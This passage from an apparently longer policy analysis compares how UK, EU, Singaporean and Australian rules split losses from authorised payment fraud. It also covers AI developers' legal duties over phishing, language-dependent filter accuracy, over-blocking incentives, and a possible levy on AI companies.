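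These systems differ most when every company has met its duties and the fraud still succeeds. The victim then usually gets the money back in the UK but bears the loss in Singapore and Australia. The British approach protects victims better, while the other two give companies a clearer reason to meet a particular standard. A country could combine them by having banks refund consumers first and then recover the money from whichever company breached its duty.

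### A loss of 5,000 under two systems

Suppose an email that appears to come from a homeowner's builder gives a new account number, and the homeowner transfers 5,000 in local currency to it. The banks carry out all their checks, and the homeowner is not grossly negligent. In the UK, the homeowner's bank deducts the full £100 and refunds £4,900, half of which it recovers from the receiving bank. Under the EU regulation, the same homeowner gets no refund because the fraudster posed as a builder.

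If the email had appeared to come from the homeowner's bank, the EU regulation would give a better result than the British scheme:

| Who bears the loss | UK, fake builder or fake bank | EU, fake builder | EU, fake bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | £100 | €5,000 | €0 |
| Homeowner's bank | £2,450 | €0 | €5,000 |
| Receiving bank | £2,450 | €0 | €0 |

In the EU's fake bank case, a hosting company might have to repay the €5,000 if it knew about a fake page used in the fraud and left it online. Some British banks, such as Nationwide and TSB, don't deduct the £100, so their customers would get the full £5,000.

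A company with an accounts department would normally get no refund for a false invoice under either system, which fits the argument that such a company can phone its supplier. It is harder to justify making the homeowner bear a €5,000 loss in one case and nothing in the other, since a well-written fake email from a builder may be just as hard to spot as one from a bank. The EU's rule makes more sense as a way to make banks protect their own names and phone numbers than as a way to decide which victims deserve help.

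### What the law requires of AI developers

None of these four systems names AI developers. PwC Legal's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (2026) lists the businesses that the EU's new payment rules cover for the first time, including hosting companies, communications providers and phone makers, but not AI developers. Laws written specifically for AI come closer, but they mostly miss ordinary fraud:

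| Law or bill | Status | Relevant rule | Why it mostly misses ordinary phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | Bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm | Fits a system built to deceive better than a general chatbot that a fraudster misuses |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks | One false invoice is not a systemic risk |
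| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents | Very high threshold for harm |
| Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | Bans developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging crime | An ordinary chatbot developer has no such intention |
| AI LEAD Act, United States | Bill introduced in September 2025 | Would let people sue over defective AI products | The victim would have to link the loss to a defect |
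| AI Fraud Deterrence Act, United States | Bill introduced in November 2025 | Would raise penalties for fraud committed with AI | Targets fraudsters, not developers |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. It names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A developer could reasonably include mass fraud by chatbots in its assessment, but a short phishing email to a clerk falls well outside the definition.

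California's law explicitly covers theft by false pretences, a form of fraud, but only when a model acts without meaningful human supervision and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Thousands of small frauds that together cost $1 billion would probably not count as one incident.

Product liability law leaves a similar gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim under it for injury, damage to property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as money sent to a fraudster. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

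Some American proposals focus on payments instead. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced bills that would give banks more freedom to combat payment fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026). The bills do not address what AI companies must do. Committee members disagreed over whether federal standards should replace state ones.

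Existing AI laws focus on rare disasters and on systems built to do harm, while phishing mostly causes small losses through systems that millions of people use honestly. Whether an AI company looks for fraudsters therefore depends mostly on its own policies, its reputation and the risk of an ordinary lawsuit.

### Duties that depend on language

None of the laws described so far requires a fraud filter to work equally well in every language a service offers. The closest rule in the EU's payment regulation is Article 53, which requires that customers be able to reach a person free of charge, at least during business hours, to report a stolen payment card or login or to unblock an account. That person must speak an official language of the country. Finland has two, Finnish and Swedish, so a bank there could apparently comply by offering help only in Swedish.

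The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, goes further in one respect by requiring very large platforms to publish how many human moderators they have for each official EU language and indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each. They must also consider linguistic differences when they assess risks. These duties require platforms to measure and report, but not to reach a particular standard, and they don't cover ordinary email.

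The case for a stronger duty is that without one, a company can save money by protecting some customers less. A Finnish user of an email service pays the same fee or sees as many adverts as a German one, but cannot tell whether the filter misses more fraud in Finnish. Other defences may also be weak in a small language, so a company cannot safely assume that another will catch what it misses.

Measuring the gap would be fairly cheap. If native speakers confirm that 3,000 emails in a language are legitimate and the filter has flagged none of them, its false positive rate is very probably below one in 1,000. Covering the EU's 24 official languages would take 72,000 emails. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take 600 hours and cost $24,000 at $40 an hour. Obtaining the emails with people's consent would probably cost more, and the service would need a separate sample of phishing to measure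 how much its filter misses.

Closing the gap costs more, especially if each company does it alone. Finnish bank customers lost about €21.9 million to phishing in 2025. If better Finnish filters prevented 5% of that, customers would save about €1.1 million a year. If ten email services each spent €300,000 a year on their own Finnish classifier, they would spend €3 million to save customers €1.1 million. If they shared the work and spent €300,000 in total, the savings would be more than three times the cost.

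For a language with a hundredth of Finland's losses, the same improvement would save only €11,000 a year. A strict duty could then lead a company to drop the language, which would hurt the people the duty was meant to protect. If the duty were instead to be equally accurate in every language, a company could meet it by making its English filter worse.

A graduated duty would avoid most of these problems:

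- **In every language a service offers:** translated warnings and a way to report fraud. These are cheap, and they don't depend on a classifier.
- **In languages with many users:** published rates of missed fraud and false alarms, from tests by native speakers.
- **In the most widely used languages:** minimum standards for both rates.
- **In small languages:** contributions to a shared collection of phishing messages, and greater reliance on evidence such as links, domains and payment patterns.

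The list of languages on an AI company's website is a poor basis for defining its duty to prevent phishing, because its model may write usable isiZulu even if the company has never advertised this. Tests should also cover combinations of languages, such as a request in Russian for an email in Finnish.

A language duty should also affect who pays. A British bank can refuse a refund if a customer was grossly negligent in ignoring a specific warning. If the customer couldn't read the warning, ignoring it is weak evidence of gross negligence. A bank that relies on a warning to refuse a refund should have to show that the customer could understand it.

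### Careless customers

British loss figures give little sign that refunds make customers careless. Losses over Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers, fell by about 21% after refunds became mandatory, according to the independent review that Regulation Tomorrow summarises. But total losses from authorised payment fraud rose again in the first half of 2026, and many other factors affect both figures.

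The £100 deduction gives customers only a weak reason to be careful, since it is 2% of a £5,000 loss. A larger deduction would hurt poorer victims most and do little to help people recognise deceptive messages. Refusing refunds to people who ignored a clear warning is better targeted, because they could have heeded it.

### Over-blocking

If missing a fraud is expensive and stopping an honest payment is free, a bank will stop too many payments. Suppose a bank has to refund €5,000 for every fraud it misses, and that holding a payment and phoning the customer costs €5 and always prevents the fraud. The bank saves money by holding any payment with a probability of fraud above:

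€5 / €5,000 = 0.1%

At that threshold, it would delay 999 honest payments for each fraudulent one. If it also had to pay customers about €20 for each needless delay, the threshold would rise to roughly 0.5%, or 199 honest payments for each fraudulent one. Email services have the opposite incentive. Making them liable would reduce the fraud they let through, but it could also fill quarantine folders with legitimate email.

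The EU's text contains some protection against this. The Council of the EU says that an unusual payment is not enough reason by itself to suspect fraud, and that a mismatched name cannot be the only reason for refusing a payment. A bank may not close an account only because another bank has reported a suspicion. The receiving bank has to return money only if the evidence of fraud is strong and leaves no other plausible explanation.

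These rules help honest customers, but they don't make the bank compensate them for lost time. Published false alarm rates would at least show whether a liability rule was leading filters with too little Finnish training data to block many legitimate Finnish invoices.

### Small firms and open-weight developers

A single large refund can hurt a small payment firm. The British regulator planned to cap refunds at £415,000 but lowered the cap to £85,000 shortly before the scheme started. City AM's *Regulator confirms U-turn on maximum amount banks must refund fraud victims* calls this a major victory for the trade bodies that had lobbied for the lower limit. The consumer group Which? said the regulator had "shamefully sidelined scam victims".

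A low limit on reimbursement protects small firms, but it leaves the largest losses with a few victims, who are even less able to spread them. Insurance or a fund that all payment firms pay into would protect small firms without leaving those losses with victims. Each firm's contributions should depend on its record of fraud, because otherwise careful firms could end up paying for a careless firm's mistakes.

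Developers of open-weight models can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer or withdraw it after release. If they were liable for every fraud committed with their models, small developers and universities might stop releasing them, while criminals kept the copies they already had. Defenders would also lose useful models, since the best Japanese filter in the experiment described earlier was a small model that anyone could retrain.

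Requiring companies that host models to monitor them, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, would put the duty on whoever can see the requests. It would cover a company that sells access to somebody else's open-weight model, but not a fraudster who rents a graphics card and runs the model privately. As Rescorla argues, policy has to manage the consequences of such misuse. This is a good reason to keep strong duties on banks and platforms, but it does not excuse a hosting company that ignores fraudsters among its customers.

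### Proving that a model wrote the message

A victim normally has only the message, and either a model or a Finnish speaker could have written a fluent Finnish email. If a model wrote it, the AI company may have a record, but the victim doesn't know which company to ask. A private copy of an open-weight model may leave no record. The EU AI Act requires developers to mark generated text so that software can recognise it, but a fraudster can remove many of these marks by rewording or translating the text.

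Even proof of authorship would not settle how much of the loss the model caused. If messages written with a model deceive 1.8 times as many people as the messages the fraudster would otherwise have sent, the share of victims attributable to the model is:

(1.8 − 1) / 1.8 = 44%

The other 56% would have fallen for the alternative. The figure of 1.8 is only an example, taken from the ratio between tailored and generic emails in Braunschweig. If a fraudster could not have written in Finnish at all, the attributable share might be close to 100%.

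Most duties do not depend on proving that a language model, rather than a person, wrote the phishing message. In either case, a British bank refunds the victim and an email service has to check the link. A regulator can also fine an AI company for failing to investigate suspicious accounts, even if it cannot trace a particular loss to those accounts.

If lawmakers want AI companies to contribute to refunds, a levy would be easier to administer than thousands of lawsuits. Suppose commercial models were involved in 10% of British authorised payment fraud and caused 44% of the losses in those cases. At the rate of the first half of 2026, the AI companies' share would be about £28 million a year. Nobody knows the true percentage, so any levy would have to start from a rough estimate. To reward prevention, the levy should be lower for companies that catch more imitation scams in independent tests,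 including tests in languages other than English.
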